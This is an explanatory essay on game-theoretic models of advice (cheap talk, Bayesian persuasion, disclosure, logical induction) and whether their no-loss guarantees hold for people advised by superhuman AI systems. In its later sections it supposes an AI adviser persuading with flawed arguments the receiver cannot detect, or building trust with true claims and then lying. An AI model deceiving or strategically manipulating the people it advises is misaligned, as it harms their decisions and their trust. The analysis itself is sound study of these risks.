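# Do Communication Models with Rational Receivers Apply to Superhuman AI Advisers?

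## What do models of advice between a sender and a receiver assume?

Economists model advice as a game between a sender, who knows something relevant to a decision, and a receiver, who hears from the sender and then makes the decision. The two may want different things, and economists use the models to work out how much information still gets through and who gains from it. They have applied the models to lobbyists, stockbrokers, prosecutors and agencies that ask a treasury for larger budgets. More recently, researchers have put AI systems in the sender's place. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tests language models as senders because companies already deploy them as advisers whose objectives only partly match the user's, such as a sales assistant meant to bring in purchases.

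The best-known conclusion in this literature is that a receiver who uses the sender's messages correctly never does worse on average by listening to them than by ignoring them, even when the sender is biased. Whether this holds for a person advised by a far smarter AI system depends on what using the messages correctly involves, and the standard papers state most of that in a few lines of set-up.

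### The parts of the model

A homeowner asks a roofer how much of her roof needs replacing. The *state* is the fact on which the right decision depends, here the share of the roof that has rotted, from 0 to 1. The roofer has inspected the roof and knows the state. His *message* is whatever he tells her. Her *action* is the share of the roof she pays him to replace. She wants the action to equal the state, since replacing too little leaves leaks and replacing too much wastes money. He also dislikes leaks, because they bring complaints, but he is paid by the square metre, so he would like her to replace somewhat more than has rotted.

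Before the roofer speaks, the owner assigns a probability to each state. Economists call these probabilities her *prior*, and the ones she holds after his message her *posterior*. Under Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a state is its prior probability times the chance that the roofer would send this message in that state, divided by the overall chance of the message. If he says "it's bad" about every roof, the message is equally likely in every state, so she learns nothing and her posterior equals her prior.

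A *strategy* is a complete rule for playing. The sender's strategy specifies which message he sends in each state, possibly with some randomness, and the receiver's strategy specifies what she does after each message. An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies, each a best reply to the other, together with beliefs for the receiver that follow from the sender's strategy by Bayes' rule. The requirement on beliefs ties what the receiver believes to what the sender does. Wolitzky (2024) lists it as a separate condition in *Lecture 4* of a graduate course at MIT.

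### Cheap talk

Most everyday advice costs nothing to give, commits nobody to anything, and cannot be verified by the listener. Economists call this *cheap talk*. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the founding model, now known as the Crawford–Sobel model. In its usual worked example, the state θ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver's loss from an action a is (a − θ)², and the sender's is (a − θ − b)², so doubling an error quadruples the loss. The *bias*, b, is the distance between the action the sender wants and the action that is best for the receiver. Suppose the roofer's bias is 0.05, so he always wants her to replace five percentage points more of the roof than has rotted.

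Even this small a bias keeps the roofer from honestly reporting the exact figure. If the owner believed every figure, a roofer who found 40% rot would say 45% and get what he wants. An owner who expected this would subtract five points, but then the roofer would say 50%, and so on. Vaguer statements can still be informative. If the roofer can choose from only a few statements, and these lead to widely separated actions, overstating the rot would lead to an action far above the one he wants, so he prefers not to exaggerate.

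In equilibrium, the sender divides the range of states into intervals and, in effect, reports only which interval contains the truth. The owner's best action is the midpoint of that interval, because she knows only that the state is somewhere inside it. At the boundary between two intervals, the roofer must be indifferent between the two midpoints, so the action he would like there (the boundary plus b) must lie exactly halfway between them. This condition fixes where the intervals lie and makes each one longer than the one below it by 4b. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) applies the same example to a company headquarters and a regional manager. In its formulas, the first of j intervals has length 1/j − 2b(j − 1). This length must be positive, so an equilibrium with j messages exists only if b is below 1/(2j(j − 1)), which is 1/4 for two messages, 1/12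 for three and 1/24 for four.

A bias of 0.05 is between 1/24 and 1/12, so at most three messages carry information. The intervals have lengths of about 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, so the cut-points are near 0.133 and 0.467. The roofer might say "nearly sound" when less than 13.3% has rotted, and she replaces 6.7%. He says "patchy" up to 46.7%, and she replaces 30%. He says "bad" above that, and she replaces 73.3%. At the first boundary, with 13.3% rot, he would like her to replace 18.3%, which is halfway between 6.7% and 30%. The reports get less precise as the damage they describe increases, which fits common sense, because a roofer who talks down the job is speaking against his own interest.

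The receiver's expected loss with j messages is 1/(12j²) + (j² − 1)b²/3. For three messages and b = 0.05 this comes to about 0.016. An owner who ignored the roofer would replace half the roof whatever he said, and her expected loss would be 1/12, or 0.083. In plainer units, her typical error (the square root of the loss) falls from about 29 percentage points of the roof to about 13. The roofer gains too. As Wolitzky shows, with these preferences the sender's expected loss is always the receiver's plus b², so both of them want as much information to get through as possible, and it is only the roofer's temptation to exaggerate that stops them. The same formulas give the best that the receiver can hope for at other biases:

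| Bias b | Most messages that carry information | Receiver's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | none | 0.083 |

Once b reaches 1/4, no informative equilibrium exists. The roofer and the owner still agree about a good deal (if there is no rot, neither wants a whole new roof), but he cannot credibly tell her any of it. The only equilibrium left is *babbling*, in which messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. Babbling is also an equilibrium at every smaller bias, because the owner is right to ignore meaningless messages, and a roofer who is being ignored has no reason to choose his words with care. At b = 0.05 there is also a two-message equilibrium, with a loss of 0.023, so the game alone does not determine how much the owner learns.

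Economists usually assume that the players reach the most informative equilibrium. Jain and Roy take one argument for this from Chen, Kartik and Sobel. Suppose a roofer has found no rot and could prove it, but wants 5% of the roof replaced. In the three-message equilibrium, his lowest message gets him 6.7%, which is closer to 5% than the 0% he would get by proving the roof sound, so he has no reason to prove it. His lowest message gets him 20% in the two-message equilibrium, and babbling gets him 50%, so in both cases he would rather prove the roof sound. The argument therefore favors the three-message equilibrium. It is sensible, but it adds an assumption to the game, and Jain and Roy concede that it cannot exclude babbling outright and that their own results fail if the players babble.

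### Bayesian persuasion

Unlike the roofer, the sender in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) can commit in advance to a known rule for releasing information, and can then neither distort nor hide what the rule produces. In the paper's example, the sender is a prosecutor and the receiver is a judge. The state is whether the defendant is guilty, and both start with a 0.3 probability of guilt. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and convicts if her posterior probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses which investigation to run, including which tests and witnesses to use, and must by law report its full outcome.

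With no investigation the judge acquits everyone, because 0.3 is below 0.5. She convicts 30% of defendants if an investigation always uncovers the truth. The prosecutor can get more convictions with a flawed investigation. The best one for him returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three-sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent people get a "guilty" result, so the judge's posterior after this result is exactly 0.5 and she convicts. (She is indifferent at 0.5, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume she then does what the prosecutor prefers.) The other 40 defendants are certainly innocent and she acquits them. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

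Bayes' rule restricts the prosecutor only by requiring the receiver's posteriors to average to the prior, as they do here: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender can produce any spread of posteriors that meets this condition, so the best rule can be found from a graph of the sender's payoff against the receiver's posterior. The most the sender can achieve is the height, at the prior, of the lowest concave curve that never falls below this graph. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 for posteriors below 0.5 and 1 from there on. The curve therefore rises as twice the prior until it reaches 1, so a prior of 0.3 gives 0.6.

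All 40 of the judge's acquittals are correct, and so are 30 of her 60 convictions. That makes 70 correct verdicts in 100, the same as if she had heard nothing and acquitted everyone. The investigation does her no harm, but only the prosecutor benefits from it.

Persuasion of this kind can also lead a receiver to a better choice than she would make herself. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (Dughmi and Xu, 2016) describes an investor who cares about short-term returns and a financial adviser who cares about long-term ones. There are two stocks, each equally likely to have a low, moderate or high short-term return (0, slightly over 1, or 2). A moderate stock has a long-term return of 1, and the others have a long-term return of 0. If the adviser reveals everything, or nothing, the expected long-term return is 1/3. If he recommends the moderate stock whenever there is exactly one, and otherwise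 picks at random, it rises to 5/9. The investor knows his rule but still follows the advice, because the recommended stock also has a slightly higher expected short-term return than the other.

Commitment is a strong assumption, though some institutions come close to it. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of clinical trials, whose sponsors must register the design before they collect any data. They also show that a sender who can commit gains at least as much as in any other communication game with the same preferences, so their model gives an upper bound on what a sender can gain by persuading a rational receiver. Hasani Balyani and colleagues instead model AI advisers with cheap talk, arguing that a language model responds after it has seen the relevant input and cannot bind itself to a policy that outsiders can verify. That seems right for a single conversation, but less clearly so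 for an adviser that the same people consult for years, since Dughmi and Xu note that something like commitment can arise over long repeated dealings, when the sender has credibility to protect.

### What the receiver has to bring

Neither the owner nor the judge is harmed in these games. Both results depend on the assumptions that the receiver shares the sender's prior, knows the sender's strategy, and can compute posteriors and equilibria.

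In the roofing example, the shared prior is the assumption that every share of rot is equally likely. The midpoint of an interval is the owner's best action only under that assumption. The roofer relies on it too, because he decides where "nearly sound" should stop from the actions he expects her to take. Her loss of 0.016 is an average over the same distribution, so it describes her real losses only if roofs rot that way. The models thus require a prior that is correct as well as shared. As the review *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) explains, this means that of all the cases in which the receiver gives some state a probability of, say, 0.5, that state should turn out true in half. The result in the judge example depends on her prior of 0.3. If she had started from 0.2, the "guilty" result would have raised her probability of guilt only to about 0.37, and the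 investigation the prosecutor chose would have produced no convictions.

A receiver must know the sender's strategy to apply Bayes' rule, because the rule requires the probability of each message in each state. Suppose the judge knew that the investigation flags every guilty defendant but not how often it flags innocent ones. Her posterior after a "guilty" result could then be anything from 0.3 (if it flags everybody) to 1 (if it flags no innocent person). She reaches 0.5 only because she knows that it flags three-sevenths of innocent defendants. Kamenica's timeline of the game includes a separate step in which the receiver observes which rule the sender has chosen before any result arrives. Dughmi and Xu say that a signal has no meaning apart from the posterior it induces.

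The homeowner's task is harder because nobody shows her the roofer's rule. She has to infer that "patchy" means 13.3% to 46.7%, which requires her to know that his bias is 0.05 and trust that he is playing the equilibrium she has in mind. Crawford and Sobel assume all this under the name "rational expectations", meaning that the receiver's beliefs about how the sender talks are correct.

Cheap talk requires much more computation from the receiver than persuasion does. Kamenica calls the receiver's behaviour in persuasion "mechanical". The judge only has to do one division and compare the result with 0.5, while the sender does the difficult optimisation. In cheap talk, the receiver has to solve the game herself before she can interpret what the sender says. The homeowner must find how many intervals fit, locate the cut-points and settle on one of several equilibria, and hers is the easiest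 case in the literature. Experts make mistakes here too. Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, published in 2021, 39 years after the original paper, identified and fixed incorrect statements in the proof that such interval equilibria exist, though the theorem itself was true. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (2023) proves that, for cheap-talk games in general, even deciding whether any equilibrium is better for the receiver than babbling is NP-complete, which means that no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

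## Why does a rational receiver never lose, on average, by listening?

The homeowner can always ignore the roofer and replace half the roof, as she would have done if he had never come. She does something else only if, after hearing him, she expects it to turn out better. So whatever he says, she expects to do at least as well as she would by ignoring him, and the same is therefore true on average over everything he might say.

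### The proof

The receiver assigns prior probability p(θ) to state θ. The sender sends message m in that state with probability q(m|θ), and the receiver gets payoff u(a, θ) from action a. If she ignores the sender, she always takes the default action d, which has the highest expected payoff under her prior. The homeowner's default is to replace half the roof, and the judge's is to acquit. The receiver's expected payoff from the default is Σ p(θ)u(d, θ), summed over the states.

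If the receiver listens, she first uses Bayes' rule to compute her posterior, p(θ)q(m|θ)/P(m), where P(m) is the overall probability of the message m. To do this she needs to know the sender's strategy, q(m|θ).

She then compares all her actions under the posterior and takes the best one, which requires that she be able to do the reasoning. The default action d is still available, so her choice is at least as good as d given the message m. Her expected payoff after m is therefore at least Σ p(θ)q(m|θ)u(d, θ)/P(m).

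The last step is to average the expected payoff from d over messages, weighting each message by its probability P(m). The P(m) cancels. The sender always sends some message, so the q(m|θ) for each state add up to 1 and drop out too. This leaves Σ p(θ)u(d, θ), which is what she would have earned on average by ignoring him. Listening is therefore at least as good on average, and it is strictly better unless d is among her best actions after every message. The argument does not depend on the sender's motives, so his bias can affect how much she gains on average but cannot make that gain negative.

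She also needs the right prior when she takes the average. If p(θ) is how often each state really occurs, and q(m|θ) is how the sender really talks, the inequality describes what will happen to her. If they are only her opinions, it describes what she *expects* to happen. A homeowner who is wrong about roofs and roofers can go through the same proof and conclude, just as confidently, that listening cannot hurt her. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* states the theorem in this second sense: a coherent agent has to believe that knowledge is worth having.

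Economists usually trace the result to David Blackwell's papers of 1951 and 1953, which prove a more general one. Blackwell showed that if a source's output is scrambled by a rule that does not depend on the state, everyone who maximises expected payoff does at least as well with the original as with the scrambled version. Ignoring the source is equivalent to scrambling it completely. Philosophers more often cite a three-page note by I. J. Good from 1967. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024), Good was answering A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. Frank Ramsey had already proved a version in the 1920s, in a note first published as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990), and Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

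Skyrms identifies two further assumptions in Good's proof. The first is that looking at the evidence changes neither the state nor the available actions. He illustrates it with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello is told to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it. The second is that the agent is certain she will update correctly and then choose the best action. Skyrms's counterexample is a prisoner who expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows. This prisoner should refuse free evidence. The theorem therefore covers advice only if it changes what the listener knows without damaging how she reasons.

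Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends the theorem to uncertain evidence, which only makes a proposition more or less probable, so a half-heard message is still worth having. But Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that the theorem does not carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs, such as someone who will say only that the chance of rot is between 20% and 60%.

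### Beliefs must average to the prior

The same cancellation also shows that the average posterior probability of a state, weighted by the chance of each message, equals its prior probability. Nobody can therefore expect new information to move her own beliefs in a particular direction, which Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) call a fundamental property of Bayesian updating in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*.

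This means that if a message moves the receiver's belief in the direction the sender wants, its absence must move her belief in the opposite direction. For example, if hearing "it's bad" raises the owner's estimate of the rot, then not hearing it must lower her estimate.

The property also limits how often a sender can make a receiver highly confident. If her prior is p, he can raise her probability to r or above in at most p/r of cases, because otherwise her average probability would exceed p. Someone who thinks a claim has a 1% chance of being true can end up at least 90% sure of it in at most about 1.1% of cases, whoever is talking to her. The judge's prior is 0.3 and she convicts at 0.5, so the prosecutor can win convictions in at most 0.3/0.5, or 60%, of cases.

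The restriction applies to beliefs, not actions. The judge's average belief that the defendant is guilty stays at 0.3, but her conviction rate rises from 0 to 60%, because she convicts once her belief reaches 0.5 and the prosecutor brings as many cases as he can to exactly that level. The restriction also assumes that the receiver starts with the right prior. If she starts with the wrong one, her beliefs can drift in a predictable direction.

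### Treating silence as bad news

Some claims come with proof. Suppose a tile supplier has a laboratory certificate stating how long his tiles last, which he can show or withhold but cannot forge. The tiles last 10, 20, 30 or 40 years, each equally likely. The homeowner pays in proportion to the lifetime she expects, so the supplier wants her estimate to be as high as possible.

If the owner took a missing certificate to mean average tiles, lasting 25 years, suppliers of 30-year and 40-year tiles would show their certificates. The tiles without certificates would then last 10 or 20 years, or 15 on average, so a supplier of 20-year tiles would do better to show his as well. That leaves only the 10-year tiles, so the owner can infer that tiles without a certificate last 10 years. She learns the lifetime of every tile even though no supplier wanted to help her. Economists call this *unraveling*.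 Kartik and colleagues credit it to Grossman and Hart (1980) and Milgrom (1981), and Grossman (1981) is the other standard reference.

The owner needs much less here than she needs for cheap talk. She does not have to find cut-points or choose between equilibria. She can simply assume the worst that is consistent with what the supplier has shown her. For this she needs to know what he would like her to believe, which is obvious, and that he has a certificate to show, which may not be. (Whether people really are this sceptical is a question for experiments.)

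Suppose half of all suppliers never had their tiles tested and cannot prove it, so a missing certificate does not necessarily mean a bad result. In equilibrium, suppliers whose tiles tested at 10 or 20 years withhold their results and pass as untested, and the owner's best estimate for tiles without a certificate is 21.7 years. The supplier of 10-year tiles gets paid for more than twice what he delivers. The owner's estimate is still right on average, but she can no longer tell how long uncertified tiles will last. Scepticism works less well the less she knows about what the sender could have shown her, which is a serious difficulty when the sender is an adviser with far more knowledge than she has.

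If it costs something to *disclose*, a supplier with moderately good results may not bother. Kartik and colleagues show that a second source of information can then leave the receiver worse off. Suppose disclosure is barely worth the cost to a supplier. If he stays silent, the owner will underrate his tiles. But if he expects someone else's evidence to correct her, he has less reason to pay for disclosure himself. The owner can lose more from his silence than she gains from the new source. If it costs something to *conceal*, extra sources encourage disclosure instead. The paper's example of a concealment cost is the $70 million fine that an American regulator imposed on Honda in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims.

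### How much the guarantee is worth

The judge gets 70 verdicts in 100 right whether or not the prosecutor investigates. The condition for a strict gain explains why. She gains only if some result makes her strictly prefer a verdict other than acquittal, and the prosecutor keeps adding false accusations until she is just indifferent. Suppose all 30 guilty defendants always get a "guilty" result, and consider different numbers of innocent people who get one too:

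| Innocent defendants with a "guilty" result (of 70) | Convictions | Correct verdicts (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 40 | 90 |
| 20 | 50 | 80 |
| 30 | 60 | 70 |
| 40 | 0 | 70 |

Each extra false accusation reduces the judge's correct verdicts by one until she reaches 70, the number she would get right alone. Beyond that she stops listening and loses nothing more. She is therefore guaranteed at least 70 correct verdicts, but she is not guaranteed any benefit from what the sender knows, because a sender who can choose his own rule has every reason to leave her with only 70.

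The guarantee also doesn't extend to individual cases. The 30 innocent people whom the judge convicts would all have gone free if she had refused to hear the evidence. The homeowner gains from listening on average, but if exactly half of her roof has rotted, she would have made the perfect choice by ignoring the roofer. Instead she hears "bad" and replaces 73.3%. In the three-message equilibrium, listening gives a worse result than ignoring him for every roof with between 40% and about 62% rot, which is more than a fifth of all roofs. Larger gains on other roofs outweigh these losses, but she cannot know in advance which kind of roof she has. Someone who makes many similar decisions will get roughly the average gain, but someone who makes one large decision is taking a favorable bet that can still lose.

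### When the receiver's own research changes what the sender does

In the proof, the sender's strategy stays fixed while the receiver decides whether to listen. If her decision about what to observe changes his strategy, Blackwell's comparison is no longer enough to determine whether she gains.

*Bayesian Elicitation* (Whitmeyer, 2020) gives an example of a company executive who must decide whether to close a local branch. The branch is viable with probability 2/3, and she earns 1 for the right decision and 0 for the wrong one. The branch manager knows whether it is viable. He would like to invest in new equipment only if it is, but he cares more about keeping the branch open. If the executive can see whether he invests, she learns nothing, because the manager of a failing branch would copy any choice that reassured her. She keeps the branch open and is right two-thirds of the time.

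Now suppose she sees only a report from a neutral middle manager. He reports "fine" whenever the branch invests. When it does not invest, he reports "fine" or "bad" with equal probability. If the manager of a failing branch behaves honestly, he has an even chance of being reported as "fine", which is just enough to make honesty worthwhile for him. The executive closes the branch when she hears "bad" and is right with probability 5/6. She does better with less information about the branch manager's behavior because he behaves differently when she has less.

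A receiver can lose, on average, by doing research before the conversation. In a companion paper, *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (Whitmeyer, 2020), the receiver gets a free public report and then hears from a fully informed sender. One example has three states (low, medium and high) and three actions. Whatever the state, the sender earns 1 from either of two actions and nothing from the third. In the best equilibrium without the report, the sender never sends the same message in the low state as in the high state. In the medium state, the sender sometimes sends the low-state message, which keeps the receiver from responding to it with the action that earns the sender nothing.

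An unfavorable report makes the low state more likely, which leaves too few medium cases to provide this cover. That equilibrium no longer exists, and the best remaining one separates high from medium, which helps the receiver less. Her expected payoff is 1.288 without the report. With it, her expected payoff is either 1.596 or 0.962 with equal probability, for an average of 1.279.

The loss is under 1%, and Whitmeyer had to construct the example with some care. He also proves that no such loss can occur in cheap talk with only two states or only two actions, provided the players reach the best equilibrium for the receiver. Nothing in the paper suggests that the effect is large or common. Whitmeyer cites a result by Abraham Neyman (1991) that information cannot hurt a player if the others do not know she has it. A client can therefore protect herself by keeping her research secret, though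 this gets harder the better the adviser is at guessing what she already knows.

### When advice leads the receiver to check less

Advice can lower the quality of decisions even when the sender is not strategic. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models an AI adviser that has no aims. The adviser produces a signal by a fixed rule that the decision maker knows, and she updates on the signal correctly. She can then gather more information at a cost before she acts. The cost of a test is the amount by which she expects it to reduce her uncertainty. Most of the paper's examples use Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, which is highest when all the states are equally likely and zero when she is sure.

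Chen and colleagues distinguish the receiver's *gross* payoff, which is the expected payoff of her final action, from her *net* payoff, which is what remains after she has paid for the information. She maximises the net payoff, but an outsider who judges only the quality of her decision sees the gross payoff.

The main example is a clinician who must decide whether to treat a patient. Of every 100 patients, 10 have a severe condition and gain 3 from treatment, 30 are at low risk and gain 1, and 60 have a contraindication and lose 3. Not treating is worth 0. Without advice, the clinician orders some tests and treats 86% of severe cases, 44% of low-risk cases and 1% of contraindicated ones. Her gross payoff is 0.364 per patient, and her net payoff after testing costs of 0.244 is 0.120.

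Now an AI system flags every severe case, with no errors. The clinician treats the flagged patients without further tests. Two in three of the rest have a contraindication, and testing to find those worth treating would now cost more than it gains, so she neither tests nor treats them. Her gross payoff falls by 17.6% to 0.300, but her net payoff rises to 0.300 because she no longer pays for tests. The severe patients gain 0.043, but the rest lose 0.107, mainly because the low-risk patients whom her tests used to find now go untreated.

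The clinician is much better off by her own measure, and Chen and colleagues prove that with entropy costs, advice can never lower the net payoff. The no-loss guarantee therefore holds for the person who does the checking, but not for a patient, who gets the decision but does not bear the cost of the tests. Someone deciding for herself has less reason to complain, because the effort she saves is her own.

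With other cost functions, even the net payoff can fall. In an example with the same treatment payoffs but quadratic costs and a different signal, advice lowers the gross payoff from 1.113 to 0.863 and the net payoff from 0.629 to 0.496. The clinician can't avoid this loss by ignoring the advice and ordering the tests she would have ordered anyway, because the cost of a test in this model depends on what she believes when she orders it. Those same tests cost her 0.484 before the advice and, judging from these figures, at least 0.616 on average after it. The advice has therefore changed her options, which Skyrms noted that Good's proof does not allow.

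Chen and colleagues also show when advice cannot lower the gross payoff. With only two states, it never does, for any actions, payoffs and costs in the class they study, but with three states it can. If the task is to sort cases into categories and the costs are entropy costs, advice never lowers the gross payoff when all categories matter equally or when there are only three. With four categories of unequal importance it can, though in their example the drop is only 0.6%. That example has three important categories and one routine one, and a decision maker advised that a case is probably routine puts less attention into telling the important ones apart.

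The paper uses constructed examples and contains no data, so it shows that the harm is possible but not how often it occurs. Its most useful result for anyone choosing an adviser is that, whenever some signal lowers the gross payoff, advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that first lowers the payoff and then raises it. In one example, the payoff is 5.36 with no advice, 4.42 with a coarse signal and 5.72 when the advice reveals the state completely. An adviser that knows everything leaves nothing to check, so the losses come from one that is good enough to stop people checking but not good enough to replace what they would have found.

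## Is an adviser that reasons better the same as one that knows more?

The roofer, the prosecutor and the tile supplier each have access to a fact that the receiver lacks. A chess coach sees the same board as his pupil, but he can help her because he works out more of what follows from the position. People often want this kind of help from an AI system, for example when they give it a contract they have already read and ask what it commits them to.

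### Why an argument tells a Bayesian receiver nothing

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) separates the two kinds of ignorance with the example of a computer whose program is known. Someone may be unsure of its output because she didn't see the coin toss that determined the input. This is *empirical uncertainty*, and she can resolve it only by finding out how the coin landed. Or she may be unsure because she hasn't worked out what the program computes, which might be whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. This is *logical uncertainty*, which she can resolve just by thinking.

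Probability theory does not allow for logical uncertainty. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, because a mathematical truth follows from anything. Anyone who obeys the rule must therefore be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. The standard models assume that every receiver already knows all the logical consequences of what it believes, a property called *logical omniscience*. I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950.

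Under Bayes' rule, a message changes the receiver's beliefs only if it is more likely in some states than in others. Suppose the coach shows his pupil that a sacrifice forces checkmate in six moves. The proof is valid in every state, so its content cannot distinguish one state from another, and a Bayesian pupil would already have found the checkmate. At most, she learns something about the coach from his decision to mention it. Similarly, she learns nothing from hearing that 8,051 is 83 × 97, or from hearing the factors of a number hundreds of digits long. A real person might have no idea what those factors are until she hears them, and then become certain of them by multiplying them together.

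An adviser who is merely smarter therefore has nothing to tell the receiver in these models, and she does equally well with or without him. The models leave out both the main benefit and the main danger of such an adviser. An omniscient receiver spots every flaw in a bad argument at once, but a false proof can completely convince a person if the mistake is too subtle for her. The no-loss guarantee does not show that clever arguments are safe to listen to, because its proof assumes that they have no effect on the listener.

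### Treating logical facts as unknown states

An obvious repair is to let the receiver assign probabilities to logical facts as if they were empirical ones. Ian Hacking took a step in this direction in 1967. According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), he relaxed the rule about implications so that it applies only once the reasoner has proved the implication. That allows her to be unsure about a digit of π, but Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the relaxed rule doesn't determine what probability she should give the digit before she has a proof.

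Barton Lipman brought a related idea into economics in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (1999). He uses a person's preferences to derive the states she considers possible, which can include logically impossible ones, such as a state in which 8,051 is prime. A proof then informs her much as news does, by ruling out states she had considered possible.

Once arguments count as evidence, the proof of the no-loss guarantee applies again, but only under the same conditions as before. Suppose the pupil thinks a sacrifice is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and the coach always wants her to play it. If it is sound, he can show her analysis in which she finds no mistake. If it is unsound, he can still produce such analysis with probability s, which depends on how much better he is than she is. After seeing analysis that she can't fault, her probability that the sacrifice is sound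 should be 1/(1 + s). This is 91% if s is 0.1. If s is 1, it stays at 50%, because she would see such analysis whether or not the sacrifice was sound.

If she knows s, she loses nothing on average by listening, though she learns less from a better arguer. If she thinks s is 0.1 when it is really 1, she will be 91% sure of claims that are true half the time. She would also find s hard to estimate from experience, because she doesn't notice the mistakes at the time. Even a receiver with the right probabilities may be unable to compute the update, since inference can be computationally hard.

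### What logical induction protects against

The traditional argument for obeying the laws of probability is that a bookmaker can otherwise sell you a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. No one with logical uncertainty can meet this standard. Suppose a bettor pays 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and the bookmaker knows that it isn't. The bettor is certain to lose her 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues, crediting the philosopher Ellery Eells, note that the bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the bettor lacks, so only a bettor who knows every logical fact is safe.

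*Logical Induction* replaces this standard with one that a computer program can meet. Each day, a reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1, which serves as its probability, for a ticket on each mathematical sentence. The ticket pays $1 if the sentence is true. A slow theorem prover publishes its results over time. A *trader* is a strategy for buying and selling tickets at the reasoner's prices, and it *exploits* the reasoner if the trader's possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses do not. For example, if the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a trader can buy one ticket a day and, once the theorem prover has published the proof, make 50 cents a day forever.

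A reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to choose its strategy on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. On day n, their algorithm takes the first n traders from a list that includes every efficient trader, limits their budgets, and combines them into one large trader. It then searches for prices at which that trader can gain at most $2⁻ⁿ, whichever sentences turn out to be true. These gains add up to at most $1 in total.

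The requirement of not being exploited is enough to make the prices obey the laws of probability in the limit. It also makes the inductor learn, long before then, to recognise patterns that it cannot yet prove. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy checking the work of Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often produced theorems without proofs. Once Hardy had verified enough of Ramanujan's claims, he could reasonably trust later ones that he could not prove himself. They prove that if an efficient method generates a list of provable sentences, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however long the proofs are.

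Versions of two results about Bayesian receivers also hold for logical inductors. The first is that, at least in the limit, they do not expect further thought to move their probabilities in a particular direction. That alone would not make thinking worthwhile, because someone who gives a claim a probability of 50%, and is sure that she will eventually believe it if and only if it is false, also expects no net change. Her position is much like that of Skyrms's prisoner with the worm in his brain. So Garrabrant and colleagues separately prove the second result, that logical inductors come to trust their own future judgement. This is close to what the no-loss guarantee requires, but it concerns the reasoner's own thinking, not an adviser's choice of what to say.

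None of this protects a reasoner from someone who can compute more than the traders can. Suppose the nth sentence is that a certain digit of π is a 7, and the digit's position grows so fast with n that no efficient trader can do better than guess. The inductor learns to price these tickets at about 10 cents, the best anyone with the traders' resources could do. An adviser who can compute the digits buys when the digit is a 7, making 90 cents one time in ten, and sells when it isn't, making 10 cents the other nine times. It averages a profit of 18 cents a ticket and never loses a bet. The inductor's 10% is right on average over all the tickets, but an adviser who chooses which tickets to offer can make the inductor wrong about every one it is offered.

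Garrabrant and colleagues say that the polynomial limit could be replaced by other definitions of efficiency, and that allowing more powerful traders gives a smarter but slower inductor. However, their algorithm runs the traders it defends against and then searches for suitable prices, so it needs more computation than any one trader. To protect herself from a superhuman adviser in this way, a receiver would need more computation than the adviser uses, and she would then hardly need its advice.

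Even against weaker traders, the protection comes only in the long run. The definition of a logical inductor rules out unlimited gains but allows large finite ones. "Logical Induction" also proves that no computable function can give, for every provable sentence, the time the inductor will take to price it near $1, so a receiver can't generally know when she has become safe. An adviser could make a thousand true claims and lie about the next one without contradicting any of these theorems, so they offer little assurance to someone making one irreversible decision.

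Garrabrant and colleagues expect that logical inductors could replace omniscient reasoners in game theory and economics. Economists could then model a receiver who can learn from an argument, but they would need to add a way of making decisions, which a logical inductor doesn't have.

### When the adviser knows how every action would turn out

A large gap in knowledge can change the outcome of an advice game even if the receiver is a perfect Bayesian. *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments* (Aybas and Callander, 2024) studies a receiver who doesn't know how actions lead to outcomes.

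Suppose a patient wants to lower her blood pressure to a target. Her doctor would rather stop slightly above it, because he worries about overtreatment. Let ψ(a) be how far above the target her blood pressure ends up on dose a. She wants ψ(a) to be 0 and he wants it to be b, so here the bias b is the distance between the outcomes they want. Each player's loss is the squared distance between the actual outcome and the one he or she wants.

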